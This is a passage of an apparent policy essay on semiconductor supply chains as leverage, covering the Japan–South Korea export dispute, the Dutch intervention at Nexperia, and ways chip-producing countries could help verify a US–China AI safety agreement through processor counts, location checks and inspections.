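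The feared shutdown of South Korean chip factories did not happen, but the dispute hurt businesses in several countries. South Korea's imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan fell from $36.3 million in 2019 to $9.4 million in 2020, according to ETNews. Kwon, in *Nikkei*, cites Japanese reporting that suppliers in Japan suffered significant damage. Makioka and Zhang found no overall fall in Japan's production of chip-related goods, partly because its hydrogen fluoride exports to the United States rose by 94.6%. Some of those exports may have gone on to South Korea.

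The study also estimates that South Korea's imports of chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands fell 54.7%. It suggests that chipmakers put off buying machines when they were unsure of getting the chemicals to use with them. A slump in the memory market that year may explain part of the fall. Either way, a country that withholds a material can hurt an ally that supplies the machines used with it.

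South Korea's efforts to replace Japanese products had stalled by 2022, and its imports from Japan were rising again, according to Asia Economy's *3 Years of Japan's Export Restrictions*. But it had also found alternative sources, increased domestic production and gained a reason to distrust Japanese suppliers. Stanford FSI warns that this kind of leverage may work only once, because the target then looks for other sources.

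Japan lifted the controls on the three materials in March 2023, after a new South Korean president proposed compensating the forced labourers through a South Korean foundation. The controls probably did little to bring about this proposal. They had been in place for nearly four years, South Korea had adapted to them, and the new president wanted better relations with Japan for other reasons.

### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia in 2025

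Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple, inexpensive chips that carmakers use in large numbers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government invoked a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods for the first time, giving itself the power to block decisions by Nexperia's management. It feared that the company's Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. A court in Amsterdam suspended him and put the shares in Nexperia held by its owner, Wingtech, under outside control.

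The Dutch government controlled decisions at Nexperia's headquarters, but the company packaged about 70% of its chips in China. On 4 October China banned exports from its factory there. The chips cost very little, but a car factory cannot finish a vehicle without them, and approving a replacement takes time. Honda halted production at a plant in Mexico later that month and subsequently estimated that the shortage would reduce its operating profit by about 150 billion yen (roughly $1 billion). Volkswagen and other carmakers warned that they might have to stop production.

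Nexperia's Dutch management also used the supply chain to apply pressure. In late October it stopped sending wafers from Europe to the Chinese packaging factory, saying the factory had not paid. Each half of the company then lacked something only the other half supplied.

China began allowing exports for civilian use in November, after talks with the United States and European governments. On 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order as a gesture of goodwill. China's pressure had met both conditions, since the shortage hurt European industry within weeks while the ban did China relatively little harm. But the pressure only partly succeeded, because the Amsterdam court did not return control to Wingtech, and in February 2026 it ordered an investigation of the company's management.

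The dispute left Nexperia divided. Its Chinese factory looked for wafers from Chinese suppliers, and the Dutch side looked for more packaging capacity outside China. Each was preparing to manage without the other, as South Korean chipmakers had done after 2019.

The Dutch government had acted to protect supplies, not to withhold them, and it does not seem to have expected such a strong Chinese response. A demand about AI safety could also provoke an unexpectedly strong response. For example, if the Netherlands restricted ASML's exports, the United States could withhold the light sources that ASML makes in California.

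### Specialising without making threats

A country can benefit from a strong supply-chain position without threatening anyone. In an essay on bottlenecks, Leicht advises middle powers to specialise in things that AI makes more valuable, such as chip production, robots, industrial data and manufacturing. As AI gets cheaper, physical production becomes a tighter limit on what people can do with it. The United States would then have a reason to offer its allies computing power, models and protection in return for their industrial capacity. Forethought, a research group, likewise recommends building factories, robots and chips rather than trying to develop frontier models.

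*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, 2026) argues that the value of a chokepoint depends on how fast the best AI models improve and how far ahead they are of cheap or open ones. Chokepoints are most valuable when progress is fast and the lead is large, because the United States then has the means and the motive to keep its best models to itself. If open models stay close behind, countries have less need to bargain for access.

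Specialisation is much less risky for the country than a halt, because it keeps earning money even if no bargain follows. It also does much less for AI safety, because the bargain Leicht has in mind is about access and security. A country could also ask for incident reports or early tests, but each request would use up some of its bargaining power.

If many countries try to strengthen their chokepoints at once, all of them may become less secure. In *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, Farrell (2026) compares this to an arms race, in which each side's defences look threatening to the others. For example, China might answer new controls on machines with controls on rare earths, and every country would then spend more on replacing its suppliers.

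*Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) proposes that small groups of countries develop products together so that each depends on the others. A member would then lose more by coercing another member or deserting the group. Desertion was the main weakness of the coalition in the example above. But such groups would need years to build this dependence, and American technology would probably remain important to most of them.

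### Verifying an agreement between the great powers

Chip producers can help verify safety agreements between governments that have accepted terms but do not trust each other. Coercion, by contrast, tries to change the mind of a government that objects to the terms. Most threats fail because the producer would have to harm its own industry to carry them out. Verification does not require that harm, but governments must first reach an agreement, which is the difficult part.

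*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the American research group MIRI (Machine Intelligence Research Institute), would create a coalition led by the United States and China to track AI chips and check how they are used. ControlAI and Conjecture's proposal would rely on a similar verification system. Another plan, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), would use a "verified slowdown" to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

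Verification could start by counting processors. TSMC could record the serial number of each one it packages, and inspectors could compare the total with the memory makers' sales. Suppose the memory makers sold 6 million HBM stacks for a processor that uses six, and 5% were faulty or damaged. The remaining 5.7 million would be enough for 950,000 processors. If TSMC had recorded only 900,000, inspectors would have to find out whether the missing memory was in storage or in 50,000 undeclared processors.

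The next step is to check where the processors are. A trusted server can send a processor a coded question and time the answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, the maximum distance is:

distance = speed of light × response time ÷ 2

Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a processor that responds to a server in Tokyo within 4 milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres away and cannot be in Shanghai. Real networks are slower than light, which makes the estimate less precise but cannot make a distant processor appear closer. Someone could still cheat by copying the secret code that identifies the processor, so the chip has to protect that code even from its owner.

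Knowing where a processor is does not reveal what it is doing. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* recommends inspecting data centres, watching them around the clock with tamper-evident cameras, and adding security features to chips, some of them through software updates. Inspectors could also compare a data centre's electricity use and network traffic with its declared work. Training a large model makes thousands of processors exchange data constantly, while answering users' questions usually involves smaller groups.

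The four countries could contribute different evidence. Taiwan has records of processors and packaging, and South Korea has records of memory. Japan and the Netherlands know where companies have installed advanced machines, which would help inspectors find undeclared chip factories. Casteels reports that in 2026 the American commerce secretary told ASML executives that one of the company's EUV machines might have reached China. ASML then said it could account for every EUV machine through remote monitoring. Company data alone may therefore not settle a dispute, and inspectors would need to check the data themselves and visit the machines.

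These records would miss much of what Huawei, SMIC and CXMT produce in China, so Beijing would have to declare their output and let inspectors into the factories. Both superpowers would also have to declare the processors they already own, including those in military or secret data centres, because supply records cannot show everything that has happened to a chip since its sale.

The United States and China would also have to agree on what to limit, who would inspect and how to respond to violations. They have made only a modest start. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* reports that in May 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two governments would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Each could support this without letting the other into its data centres.

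Tran thinks middle powers could provide the trusted inspectors. The Netherlands and Japan would struggle in this role because they already restrict exports to China under American pressure. China would not accept inspectors from the Taiwanese government, though it might accept records from TSMC if a neutral body checked them. Singapore or an international organisation might be more acceptable to both sides, with the chip-producing countries supplying data and technical experts.

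An agreement would make it easier to withhold supplies from a country that broke it. If China trained a forbidden model, the United States would support cutting off supplies and would not punish ASML for taking part. If the United States broke the agreement, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would again have to act against the country that supplies them with components and helps defend them. China might support them, but Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could hardly rely on it for protection.
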